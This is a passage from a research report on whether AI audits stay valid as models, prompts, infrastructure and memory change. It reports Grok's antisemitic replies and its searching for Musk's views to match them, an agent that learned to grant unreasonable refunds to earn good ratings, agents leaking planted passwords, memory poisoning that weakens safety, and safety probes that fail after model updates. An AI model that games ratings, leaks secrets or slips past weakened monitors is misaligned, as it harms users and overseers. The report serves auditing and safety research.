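Editing a system prompt takes minutes and can change behaviour as much as training does. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) tested two Gemini models and found that a security-oriented system prompt raised recall, the share of real cases a model identifies, by 32 percentage points in one and 37 in the other.

*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) tested 13 models on the same questions under different system prompts. The prompts changed how readily a model refused more than how well it distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones. A stricter prompt may therefore block more harmful requests mainly by blocking more requests of every kind, so a retest after a prompt change needs to include both harmful and harmless requests.

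Prompt wording that looks minor may have the largest effect on behaviour. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) examined the internal processing of 17 models and found that prompts setting a persona or an output format changed it deeply, while safety instructions barely affected it. Deeper internal changes tended to go with larger effects on behaviour (a correlation of 0.76). In the hiring assistant, telling it to sound like a tough, experienced recruiter might therefore affect the scores more than adding a line about fairness, although the employer would probably consider the first a matter of style.

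The New York Times tested how changes to the system prompt affected Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, reporters asked Grok 41 political questions using the system prompts that xAI had applied on different dates. By the version of 11 July 2025, the answers to more than half of the questions had moved to the political right. They moved most on government and the economy, while answers on social topics such as abortion still leaned left.

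### The change to Grok's instructions in July 2025

On 8 July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI later attributed this to a software update, in an explanation quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). The update, made at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, accidentally added a set of old instructions to the input that the software prepares for Grok. xAI tested the instructions separately and blamed three of them: not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone and context of a post, and to reply like a human and keep the conversation engaging. In threads that contained extremist posts, Grok echoed them. xAI switched the chatbot off on X after 16 hours.

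xAI's account may be incomplete. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports that xAI had already changed Grok's public instructions over the 4 July weekend, telling it not to avoid politically incorrect claims. The accidental instructions may have made an intended change worse.

Neither of the simple rules would have required a re-audit, because xAI says that the underlying language model was not involved. Even a rule that covered edits to the system prompt might have failed, because the July instructions came in through a software update and nobody had meant to edit the prompt. Two months earlier, after what xAI called an unauthorised change to the prompt, the company had promised checks to stop anyone from modifying Grok's prompts without review, according to the *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025) from Senator Hickenlooper's office.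 To catch the July change, xAI would have had to compare the text that reached the model with the text it had approved.

It is less clear whether xAI's tests would have found the fault. Its full statement, reprinted on the web page *Groks instructies*, describes testing the complete chatbot, including its system prompt and tools, across the range of people who use X. xAI doesn't say whether it ran these tests on this update. To confirm the repair, it simulated the posts and threads that had set off the offensive replies. Running the same kind of simulation before release could well have exposed the fault.

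### Filters, computing budgets and tools

Loosening a filter can multiply a system's failures. Suppose a model complies with 10% of dangerous requests and a filter blocks 90% of those answers, so 1% of dangerous requests succeed. If the provider loosens the filter to reduce false alarms and it then blocks only 70%, 3% succeed. An auditor who tested the complete system before the change would have reported a third of the new failure rate.

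A larger computing budget can have a similar effect, for instance by letting a system attempt the same task more times. An agent that breaks into a test server on one attempt in 20 would have a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 independent attempts. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026), which tracks the security of AI-written code across successive model versions, also reached different conclusions depending on the number of attempts. Google's newest models had significantly narrowed the gap between working code and secure code when each model had 50 attempts, but not when it had one. Auditors should therefore report the computing budget they used, and a large increase in that budget is a reason to test again.

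When an AI system uses tools, its behaviour depends on what they return. Willison (2025) reproduces xAI's explanation of two faults it found in its new model, Grok 4, in July 2025. When users asked for its surname, the model had none, so it searched the web and found a viral meme about "MechaHitler". When they asked for its opinion, it sometimes searched for the views of xAI or Musk to match them. According to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views*, the system prompt contained no instruction to consult Musk.

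xAI responded by editing the prompt. The surname fault needed no change by xAI at all, only a model with a search tool and a meme that had spread within days. An audit a month earlier could not have found it with the same question, because the search would have returned something else.

### Anthropic's three infrastructure faults

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults in how the company served its Claude models. These faults made the models give worse answers in August and September 2025.

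The first began on 5 August, when Anthropic's system started sending 0.8% of requests for the Claude Sonnet 4 model to servers configured for much longer texts. On 29 August engineers made a routine change to how they spread work across servers, which unintentionally sent many more requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of the model's requests were misrouted. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted.

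The second fault came from a wrong setting on some servers on 25 August. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense, so a Thai word could appear in an English answer.

The third bug came from an attempted repair. In December 2024 Anthropic found that its software sometimes dropped the most likely token, and it added a workaround. In late August it rewrote the code and removed the workaround, believing it had fixed the cause. The workaround had been hiding a deeper fault in a compiler, the program that translates code for the chips. This fault produced completely wrong results, but only when the system processed certain numbers of requests together, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

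Users began to complain in early August. Anthropic began investigating late that month and finished the last repair on 18 September. Its evaluations had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Its privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read, and the three faults produced different symptoms on different services.

An outside auditor could also easily have missed the first fault. In early August, an auditor who sent 200 independent test requests would have had a 20% chance of never reaching a wrongly configured server. The real chance was higher, because the system tended to send a user's follow-up requests to the same server. An auditor who used Claude through Google's cloud service, where the fault affected fewer than 0.0004% of requests, would almost certainly have missed it.

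Anthropic describes poorer quality, not weaker safeguards, so these faults would have invalidated only some audits. They would have made an audit of how reliably Claude writes correct code out of date. An audit of whether Claude refuses to help make weapons may have remained valid, though Anthropic's report doesn't address this.

Smaller faults of this kind are hard to distinguish from random variation. In *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a database function written with Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next. The researchers suspected an unannounced infrastructure change, but a single failure could also be due to chance.

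The three company cases compare as follows:

| Case | What changed | Re-audit if any change to the weights counts? | Re-audit if only large training runs count? | Would the tests then in use have found the fault? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | The weights, through new scores in training | Yes | Probably not | No. None measured sycophancy, though some testers were uneasy |
| Grok, July 2025 | The instructions, through a software update | No | No | Possibly, if xAI had run its tests of the complete chatbot on this update |
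| Claude, August and September 2025 | Routing, server settings and token selection | No | No | No. The evaluations missed the poorer answers |

### How often do ordinary updates do harm?

The three cases can't show what share of harmful changes a rule based on weights would catch. The companies published their accounts because something had gone visibly wrong, so the record leaves out harmless edits to system prompts and harmful changes that no one noticed. The experiments have a related bias, since researchers tend to choose training data and compression levels that they expect to do damage.

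OpenAI says that it had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, and it withdrew one. One withdrawal in five is compatible with any underlying rate from under 1% to about 70%, so it doesn't establish a true rate of one in five, which would easily justify re-auditing every such update. Withdrawals also reflect only the harm that OpenAI noticed and judged serious enough to reverse.

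Studies that retest successive versions provide better evidence, because researchers decide what to measure before they know how an update turned out. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) tested eight releases from four model families in two phases. The success rate of hostile prompts rose by 8% for GPT models and 10% for Claude models, and fell by 7% for Pixtral and 5% for Qwen. In the GPT models, attacks that included images succeeded more often but text-only attacks succeeded slightly less often, so an auditor who repeated only the text tests would have reported an improvement.

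The timing of tests also affects what they find. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* reports that in three model families, Qwen, Z.ai and Moonshot, the gap between working and secure code widened after the first versions but was smaller in the newest versions than in the first. An auditor who examined only the first and newest versions would have missed the period when the gap was widest. An annual audit can similarly miss a fault that appears and disappears between audits.

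New versions can also break things that have little to do with safety. *Test Before You Deploy* gave the same programming tasks to several versions of Claude. Some versions added explanations to answers that should have contained only code, and one wrote JavaScript instead of Python. Results stayed stable for database and login functions but varied more for tasks that required data in a fixed format. If the hiring assistant's model wrote "eight out of ten" instead of "8", the employer's software might have no score to record. The test was small and manual, so it shows what kinds of failure to expect but not how common they are.

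These studies mostly compare major releases. Companies make far more small changes between releases, and these are harder to measure because their effects may be no larger than a model's normal variation. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an early study in which Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found large changes on several tasks. They also measured normal variation by asking the same version the same questions twice, and its answers differed 2.8% of the time in one check and 7.0% in another.

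## Can anyone outside the provider tell when a model has changed?

An event can trigger a new audit only if someone notices it and tells the auditor. When a provider replaces a model, a customer such as the employer with the hiring assistant can find out from an announcement or the version name in the model's responses. The customer can also send the same prompts repeatedly and compare the answers. Researchers have recently tested how well each method works.

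### The same audit a year later

Facchini ran the same fairness audit in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, making 248,400 model calls in total. Each model played a venture capitalist who reads a short pitch, decides whether to invest and names an amount in euros. In the main test, the pitch was always for an AI language-learning tool, and only the founder's name, pronouns and university varied. The 36 names suggested men and women of six origins. The universities were Harvard, Oxford and Tsinghua, plus a less prestigious one in each of the same countries. Each run tested the 216 combinations of name and university 25 times, for a total of 5,400 calls.

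All the models gave more money to founders from elite universities. Facchini measures this premium with Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the amounts. A year later, OpenAI's gpt-4.1 was the only one of the four original models still available under the same name. Its premium had fallen from d = 0.47 to 0.37, or from about €17,000 to €13,000 per founder. Its earlier advantage for French names over white American ones (d = 0.30) had disappeared.

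The strength of this evidence depends on what counts as an independent observation. If every call counts, the fall in the elite premium is statistically significant, even after correcting for nine tested effects. If the 36 names are treated as the sample, as they should be for conclusions about founders with other names, none of the nine changes is individually significant, but a joint test still shows that the overall pattern changed (p = 0.005). Ordinary variation is a less likely explanation because the prompts were identical in both years and the premium barely moved in a repeat five weeks later (d = 0.38).

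The cause is unknown. OpenAI may have served the same model differently (version drift) or put another model behind the name (product drift), and the answers can't show which. The 2025 records also show only which model name the software was written to request, not which model answered.

The other three models from 2025 were no longer available to re-audit. Google and Mistral had retired theirs, and the hosting company Together AI had withdrawn DeepSeek-V3.1 from the service used in the first audit. Facchini tested their successors instead. DeepSeek's new model favoured elite founders in a different way:

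| Advantage of elite founders | DeepSeek-V3.1, 2025 | DeepSeek-V4, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Share who received an investment | 7 percentage points higher | 33 percentage points higher |
| Average amount among those funded | €30,435 more | €9,403 more |

The gap in the amounts given to funded founders shrank by two thirds, but elite founders' advantage moved to the decision to invest. The new model funded about 91% of elite founders, up from 62%, while the share of other founders who received money hardly changed, from about 56% to 57%. An auditor who compared only the amounts would have reported a smaller gap and missed this shift.

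The choice of measure also mattered for Mistral. The premium in euros fell from €24,084 to €19,691, but Cohen's d rose from 0.23 to 0.51 because the new model's amounts varied much less. These comparisons mix a change of model with the passage of a year. Only OpenAI's old and new models were tested on the same day. Their overall patterns differed, but the difference in the elite premium was not significant after correction.

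### A bias that outlasts the evidence for it

From these results, Facchini develops a theory of "evidence anchoring", in which the useful life of an audit result depends on whether the audited property belongs to one model or to a class of models, and on who controls changes to the model. If a bias is common to the class and the provider controls the model, the bias can persist while the measurements of it go out of date. One remedy would be to audit a provider's successive models as a class. Another would be to require providers to give notice of changes and to name the exact model in every response.

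The bias did persist. The elite premium was positive in all 16 runs of the main test. When Facchini added pitches from other industries, it was statistically supported in 33 of 36 combinations of model and pitch. A 2025 warning that these models favoured elite founders would therefore still have been correct in 2026, although its figures would have been wrong. But Facchini chose this bias partly because it was large and appeared in every model. A rarer fault, such as a weakness to one kind of hidden instruction, might easily vanish or appear with a new model.

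When Facchini repeated the measurements five weeks later, three of the six models showed no significant change after correction. The premium of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 rose from 0.71 to 0.88, a robust change, although the model name returned with each response stayed the same. The premium of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol halved from 0.34 to 0.17, but only the analysis that counts every call supports this. Google had replaced the sixth model. Because Facchini repeated the measurements only once, it is unclear how much of the change was normal variation. GPT-5.6 Sol's premium differed almost as much between the two halves of a single run as it did over the five weeks.

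The study is a single-author preprint about one kind of decision, and Facchini developed the theory after collecting the first two rounds of data. It is better evidence that an audit's figures can go out of date within a year than that they usually do.

### How much notice providers give

Facchini also examined the public documents of six companies in October 2026. The minimum notice they promise before withdrawing a generally available model ranges from none to six months:

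| Company | Promised notice | Notice given for the audited model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Six months | Three months |
| Mistral | Six months | Three months |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Model not yet withdrawn |
| Together AI | Two to three weeks, or three days for a redirect to another model | Only the removal date is documented |
| Google | None | Three and a half months |

OpenAI and Mistral both gave half the notice they had promised. OpenAI's policy allows a shorter period for safety or compliance reasons, but the company gave no reason in this case. The companies can also edit the documentation that contains these promises. None of the contracts guarantees that a particular model will stay the same or that the customer will hear about changes.

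These periods apply when a company retires or replaces a model, which happens on a definite date. Most version drift has no public date. OpenAI says it changes its infrastructure configuration a few times a year and that this can alter a model's output. Anthropic promises that its fixed versions will not change, but the promise excludes infrastructure, routing, safety filters and default settings. It did announce one such change in July 2026, when it brought back Claude Fable 5 with the same weights and a new safety filter.

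A customer who doesn't read the provider's changelog can miss even an announced replacement. On 8 October 2026, Google reported in its changelog that requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash now went to Gemini 3.8 Flash. According to Facchini, the response did not reveal the switch. The employer would therefore have to check the changelog regularly or pay someone to do it.

### What the Silent Updates Scorecard found

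Abraham and Bucknall scored nine model providers and seven hosting companies on how well outsiders can follow changes to their models. Their Silent Updates Scorecard has 29 questions for providers, on topics such as version names, changelogs, retirement policies and safety evaluations. The providers averaged 16.4 points out of 37, or 44.4%. OpenAI scored highest with 23 points and Meta lowest with 8.

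| What outsiders can find | Providers |
|---|---|
| Version names or dates in the programming interface | 9 of 9 |
| A public changelog | 8 of 9 |
| Safety results expressed in numbers | 7 of 9 |
| A documented way to request a fixed snapshot | 5 of 9 |
| A central list showing which snapshot each alias refers to | 2 of 9 |
| A safety evaluation that names the exact snapshot tested | 1 of 9 |
| A way to match a response to the evaluation of the model that produced it | 0 of 9 |

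The last row matters most to an auditor. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5, for example, gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while customers request dated snapshots such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07". The report doesn't say which snapshot OpenAI tested. Anthropic names the snapshot, but customers still have to trust that their requests go to it.

An alias can stay the same while the model behind it changes many times. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases over 19 months. Changes to chatbots are even harder to track, because none of the seven providers to which the question applied disclosed which dated snapshot its chatbot was using.

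Replicate, a hosting company, labels each deployed model version with a content hash, a code calculated from its files. An auditor can record the code and check later whether the files are the same. No other company in the sample offers this.

Providers may also restrict outside testing. In Abraham and Bucknall's reading, the terms of six of the nine providers could prevent independent benchmarking. Cohere explicitly forbids it, while the other five more broadly ban using their services to compete with them. A customer that wants to monitor a model continuously should check that its contract allows this.

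The exact scores need some caution. One person did the scoring, and although a co-author checked whether the evidence supported each score, nobody scored the companies independently a second time. The paper also contradicts itself in places:

- The text calls Cohere the highest-scoring provider, but the table ranks OpenAI first. Cohere has one point fewer and a slightly higher percentage, because two questions about chatbots didn't apply to it.
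- The average of the nine percentages in the table is 45.0%. The figure of 44.4% divides the average score by 37, although the maximum for Cohere and AI21 was 35.
- The text says that four of nine providers document changes in the behaviour of existing versions, but the code beside it says three.
- Six hosts score three out of four for transparency. Four of them could have earned at most two points, since only Together AI discloses numerical precision and only Replicate provides content hashes.

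None of these errors affects the finding that no provider lets outsiders match a response to an evaluation. The Scorecard measures what companies disclose, not how often they change their models without telling anyone.

### Detecting changes with repeated prompts

An outsider can look for undisclosed changes by sending a model the same prompts at different times. Answers vary even when nothing has changed, so the tester collects many from each period and checks whether the two sets differ by more than chance would explain.

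A permutation test is a common way to decide whether a model has changed. The tester measures the gap between the old and new answers, then pools them and repeatedly splits them at random into two groups, measuring the gap each time. If the real gap is larger than 99% of the random ones, it is unlikely to be due to chance.

Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, describe Stability Monitor, a system for detecting such changes. It sends 800 short requests, converts the answers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and compares this "fingerprint" with an earlier one. It adds up the evidence from successive fingerprints and reports a change when the total passes a threshold. In trials with hourly fingerprints, it detected a change of model family, version, serving software or quantization from the first fingerprint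 after the change. It needed 18 fingerprints to detect a slight reduction in temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are. The researchers were testing their own system, and they don't report a general rate of false alarms or missed changes.

Other methods need far fewer requests. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that sends the single letter "x" and asks for one token in reply. Some providers also return log probabilities, which show how likely the model was to produce each of several tokens. These numbers shift slightly when the weights change, even if the chosen token stays the same. The tester averages them over several requests and runs a permutation test. The method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. However, only 23% of the services the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway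 to many providers, returned log probabilities.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect changes using only the text of the replies. It relies on "border inputs", prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the model's first choice. With the temperature at zero, a model gives the same first token every time for most prompts, but on a border input it may switch between the two. A tiny change in the weights usually breaks the tie, so the model gives only one of them. To find border inputs, the tester sends many short prompts three times each and keeps those that produce different replies. About three quarters of 131 services had at least one border input.

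Suppose a border input produces "yes" and "no" equally often. Three identical new replies may mean the model has changed, but an unchanged model would also give them 25% of the time (2 × 0.5³). With ten replies, the chance of such a false alarm falls to 0.2%. The tester can instead collect three replies to each of five such prompts. If the prompts behave independently, an unchanged model would give three identical replies on every prompt in only about one in 1,000 checks.

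The next table compares three methods by accuracy and by the cost of hourly checks at GPT-4.1 prices. The accuracy score is the chance that a method gives a higher reading to a changed model than to an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Method | Accuracy score | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.88 | $332 |
| Log probabilities of one token | 0.92 | $0.14 |
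| Border inputs | 0.90 | $2.20 |

The first two figures come from the same experiment. The third comes from a later experiment with different models and changes, so small differences in accuracy between it and the first two mean little. All three methods cost very little compared with a $50,000 audit.

Frequent checks increase the number of false alarms. A test that wrongly reports a change 1% of the time would raise about 88 false alarms a year if it ran every hour. Testers can avoid most of these with a stricter threshold, but they then miss more small changes.

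Two studies applied these methods to working services. Chauvin and colleagues used log probabilities to check 189 services hourly, for a combined 42.8 years of observation. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per service per year, 34 of them in models with public weights. They found none in 19 services run by OpenAI. Of the four providers they asked about earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply and two declined to give details, so the number of false alarms is unknown.

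Chauvin and colleagues used border inputs to check 53 mostly inexpensive services once a day for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. One change matched an announcement by Together AI that it had redirected requests for an old Mistral model to a newer one. That is about 2.4 changes per service per year, but the estimate is rough because the period was so short.

Some methods address the risk that a provider recognises the tests and sends the expected answers only to the tester. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compares a provider's answers with those of an authentic copy of the model that the tester runs, using requests designed not to stand out. This requires access to the original weights, so an outsider can't use it to check a closed model. *You've Changed* (2025) compares features of larger samples of a model's writing,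 which doesn't require a copy.

### What a detected difference does not show

An alarm shows that the answers have changed, but not why they changed or whether the change matters. In December 2025, Stability Monitor reported a change in a model served by the company Parasail. Leshin and colleagues write that Parasail confirmed it had moved to another hardware supplier after a machine failed. In the log-probability study, one detected change was probably a superficial change to the tokenizer, because the probabilities had stayed the same. Neither case shows that a model had become less safe.

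The tests most sensitive to model changes are the least informative about harm. With a border input, two tokens are tied as the model's next output, so a tiny change to the model can change which one it produces. That difference may have nothing to do with how the hiring assistant scores applicants. To find out whether an update has made the scores unfair, the employer has to run the paired applications again.

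The lack of an alarm doesn't prove that a system is safe, either. A stricter filter for dangerous requests probably wouldn't change the reply to the letter "x". Chauvin and colleagues also found it hard to detect LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs less computing power and changes the weights much less. A fault that affects few requests, such as Anthropic's misrouting in early August 2025, is also easy to miss, especially with a daily check of only 15 requests.

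### What this means for triggers and schedules

A yearly audit can remain in use after the model it describes has been withdrawn. If Facchini's audit of September 2025 had served as evidence for 12 months, as a bias audit can under New York City's rule, three of the four models would have been withdrawn from the audited service three and a half to four months before the period ended. A re-audit trigger based on retirement notices would have dealt with this, because all three withdrawal dates were public.

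The same trigger would have missed the change in gpt-4.1, whose name stayed the same. Facchini concludes that model changes should trigger re-audits, but the study's own example of version drift shows why a company can't rely on announcements alone. It would also need to monitor the model's behaviour or schedule an audit.

Monitoring can supply the missing triggers, but at 2.4 alarms a year, a full audit after each one would cost the employer about $120,000 a year, and many of the audits would probably find nothing important. It would be cheaper to run a small targeted test after each alarm and call the auditor only if the test shows a problem.

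In the cost model's earlier example, the combined policy cost $113,000 a year, assuming the employer noticed every change on its list of triggers. If it notices only half of them, it pays for half as many triggered audits, but the triggers catch 40% of harmful changes instead of 80%. The best interval for the scheduled backstop falls from 19 months to 11, and the total cost rises to about $135,000 a year, only $7,000 less than with scheduled audits alone. An employer that doesn't realise it is missing changes might keep the 19-month interval. Its costs would then be about $151,000 a year, more than with scheduled audits alone.

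## Does an audit stay valid while the system goes on learning and remembering?

When a provider replaces a model or edits a prompt, the change happens on a particular day, even if nobody announces it. Other systems change a little every time people use them. In continual learning, the developer keeps training the model after launch, changing its weights in many small steps. With persistent memory, the weights stay fixed while stored text builds up, such as the recruiters' comments in the hiring assistant. Agents may also write their own tools and keep them for later tasks. Auditing after every training step or stored comment would be far too expensive, and no single step or comment is an obvious trigger.

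### Models that go on training

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested several systems that improve themselves. In one method, Absolute-Zero, a model sets itself programming problems and learns from trying to solve them. The researchers trained two Qwen models with 7 billion parameters this way for 200 steps, and every ten steps they measured the share of safe responses to a standard set of harmful requests. The share drifted downwards over the whole run. Self-training can weaken safety even when the training data a model generates contain nothing explicitly harmful. A short round of safety training on one Absolute-Zero model raised its share of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its level before self-training.

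In *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained two small models for five generations, each time on text that the previous generation had written. They gave control models the same amount of training on real text, to separate the effect of the synthetic text from that of further training. By the fifth generation, perplexity on real text was 2.13 times the control's for one model and 1.46 times for the other, meaning that both predicted ordinary writing less well than their controls. Training only on a model's own output is an extreme case, and neither study shows how fast a commercial model would decline. Following the FDA's advice to also compare each update with the original would help expose such a decline.

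### Agents that store strategies and tools

Behaviour can change as much when the weights stay fixed. Shao and colleagues let a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B work through three rounds of real software problems and write down strategies that had helped. They then asked it for harmful code, with the strategies in its prompt. In a separate experiment, an optimiser spent 20 rounds rearranging the steps by which another system wrote code. Adding a caution to the prompt undid only part of the damage in each case:

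| System and measure | At the start | After it evolved | With a caution in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with stored strategies: harmful requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Agent with stored strategies: attacks that succeeded | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| System with a new workflow: harmful requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| System with a new workflow: attacks that succeeded | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

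The new workflow, which looked harmless, generated three answers and combined them into one. The combining step tended to favour the most detailed answer, which for a harmful request could be the most dangerous.

The first experiment compares an agent without memory to one with stored strategies, so the extra text alone might explain part of the fall in refusals. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) gives some reason to doubt this. Padding the prompt to about 790,000 tokens changed accuracy by less than four percentage points, although that study measured task success, not safety. It also found that four agents managing their own memory improved at first and then got worse, and one ended up performing worse than it had with no memory. An audit at the peak would have overestimated how well the agent performed later.

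Memory can also cause a sudden change. Shao and colleagues simulated a customer service agent for 100 rounds and gave it ten test queries every ten rounds. Its safety was stable until it collapsed at round 60. According to the logs, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60, received a high rating, and then treated refunds as the way to earn good ratings. The researchers also wrote 40 cases in which past successes pointed towards a bad decision. Seven leading models made the unsafe choice 71.8% of the time on average, but never when the memory was empty. The researchers designed these cases to elicit unsafe choices, so the figure doesn't measure how often this happens in ordinary use.

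Shao and colleagues tested self-made tools by giving agents 25 pairs of tasks. The first task in each pair was harmless and might lead the agent to write a tool, such as one that unpacks compressed archives. In the second, careless use of the tool could do damage, for example if an archive contained a file path crafted to reach system files. Across eight models, 65.5% of the second tasks ended unsafely. The tool itself was insecure in just over half of these failures. In the rest, the tool was sound but the agent skipped a necessary check when using it, so an auditor who inspected only the stored tools would have missed nearly half of the failures. There is no matching figure for agents that write fresh code each time, so the result doesn't prove that keeping tools made the agents less safe.

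### Separating the effect of memory

A rising number of incidents is weak evidence that memory is the cause. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) ran an email assistant on one Enron employee's mailbox from the period before the energy company collapsed. Violations, such as leaks of private information, accumulated with and without memory, partly because the emails were becoming more sensitive.

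The researchers therefore designed a test that varies only the agent's memory. They replayed the first few hundred interactions to fill the memory, froze a copy, and ran a fixed set of 40 requests against it without letting the agent store anything new. They also ran each request with no memory. They counted a violation as memory-induced only if the response with memory was unsafe, the response without memory was safe, and they could trace the unsafe content to something stored. They repeated this every 200 interactions for eight memory designs.

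In two simulated offices, a medical practice and a university registrar, designs that search widely through old memories reached violation rates of 30–50%, while a design that mainly uses recent memories stayed at about 10–20%. The upward trend in violations mostly persisted when the researchers shuffled the order of past interactions, so the accumulated content mattered more than its order. The rates are inflated because the researchers chose requests that had caused at least one design to fail in a pilot, but randomly chosen requests showed the same trend at lower rates. With 40 requests, a measured rate of 30% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so the trend is better evidence than any single rate.

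Al-Tawaha and colleagues then tested agents that work directly on a user's computer. They planted unique dummy passwords and added up to 20,000 tokens of harmless notes about a developer's routine work. In all seven combinations of model and platform, the agents leaked passwords more often as the notes accumulated. With GPT-5.4, the rate levelled off at 10% (two of 20 test tasks) on one platform and reached 30% (six of 20) on the other. An audit of an agent on one platform may therefore be a poor guide to the same model on another.

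Nobody attacked the agents in the tests above, but *MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) added hostile entries, unreliable tool results and biased feedback to agents' stored memories. It reports that the agents became substantially less safe, and that fixed warnings in the prompt were not enough to prevent this.

### Do probes survive further training?

An interpretability audit examines a model's internal activity as well as its answers. As a model reads text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called activations. A probe is a classifier trained on these numbers to detect a property, such as a harmful request. For activations x, a linear probe calculates the score w·x + b, where w is a list of learned weights and b is a constant. A high score suggests that the property is present. Because the probe was fitted to one model's activations, training the model further could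 make the scores wrong.

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two models, froze them and applied them after 12 kinds of update. Duan measured their accuracy by AUC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. After quantization, only about 2% of the probes lost 0.05 or more. After fine-tuning with LoRA, 43% did, rising to 54% when the fine-tuning started from a quantized model. Roughly one in seven fine-tuning cases left a probe below 0.70, Duan's limit for a usable probe. Privacy probes, which detect personal data, were the most fragile, with large drops in 57% of cases. The figure was 8% for probes that separate unsafe requests from safe ones that sound alarming.

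Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, found probes to be much more durable. He trained probes to detect harmful requests on four base models (models not yet trained as assistants), then applied them unchanged to a chat version and a distilled reasoning version of each. The direction that separates unsafe from safe prompts had turned by 17 to 35 degrees in the new versions. If nothing else had changed, a probe would keep a share of the separation equal to the cosine of the angle, or 82% at 35 degrees. That is still enough to tell the two groups apart, and the probes' AUC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027 on the main test.

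The two results conflict less than they seem to. Tsatsos used XSTest, and Duan trained the most durable of the four kinds of probe on the same prompts. Tsatsos also picked the layer where the base model separated the prompts best, while Duan averaged over six fixed layers, including some where the signal is hard to read. Other studies of chat training are also encouraging. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025), probes for true and false statements, trained on a base Mistral model, were about as accurate on its chat version as probes trained on that version. *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models* (2025) reports strong transfer for many of the facts it tested.

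A durable probe can still be inaccurate. On a second set of prompts, Tsatsos's probes flagged 29–42% of benign requests that sounded harmful, so they were partly reacting to alarming language.

Auditors may be able to repair a probe with little work. Duan ran the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models, calculated a mapping from the new activations to the old ones, and applied the original probe to the result. This repaired all 111 stale probes in that test. The standard was lenient, since a probe counted as repaired if it regained half of its lost AUC or rose above 0.70. However, the fragile privacy probes recovered almost completely. The information had usually survived the update in a slightly different form.

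Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, avoid the mapping. They describe each prompt by how similar its activations are to those of several hundred reference examples. Probes built this way held up better than standard ones after fine-tuning and quantization. They often transferred between unrelated models too, but a transferred probe that predicts whether a maths answer will be correct scored 0.52 on GPT-OSS-20B, close to guessing, while a probe trained on that model reached 0.79. An auditor therefore has to check an old probe on some labelled examples from the new model before relying on it.

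### Do sparse autoencoders survive?

A probe detects one property chosen in advance. A sparse autoencoder splits activations into thousands of features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts such as Python programming. Only a few features are active at a time, and adding them up approximately reconstructs the original activations. After an update, the reconstruction may become inaccurate, or it may stay accurate while individual features come to represent different concepts.

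Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can often still reconstruct a model's activity after the model changes. *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models* found that autoencoders trained on base models worked well on the chat versions of two models but failed on a third, Gemma v1 2B. The method of change also matters. In *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026), the number of weights removed was a poor guide to the damage, because removing half of them raised the unexplained share of one model's activity from 1.1% to 2.4% with one method and to 7.7% with another.

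The meaning of features is less stable. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) applied autoencoders trained on the base models to the chat versions of six models. Reconstruction was only 7–9% worse, but the same features often became active on different text. In one model, only five of the 64 features that responded most distinctively to harmful instructions before chat training were still in the top 64 afterwards. An auditor who kept monitoring the original 64 would have missed most of the features that responded most distinctively after training.

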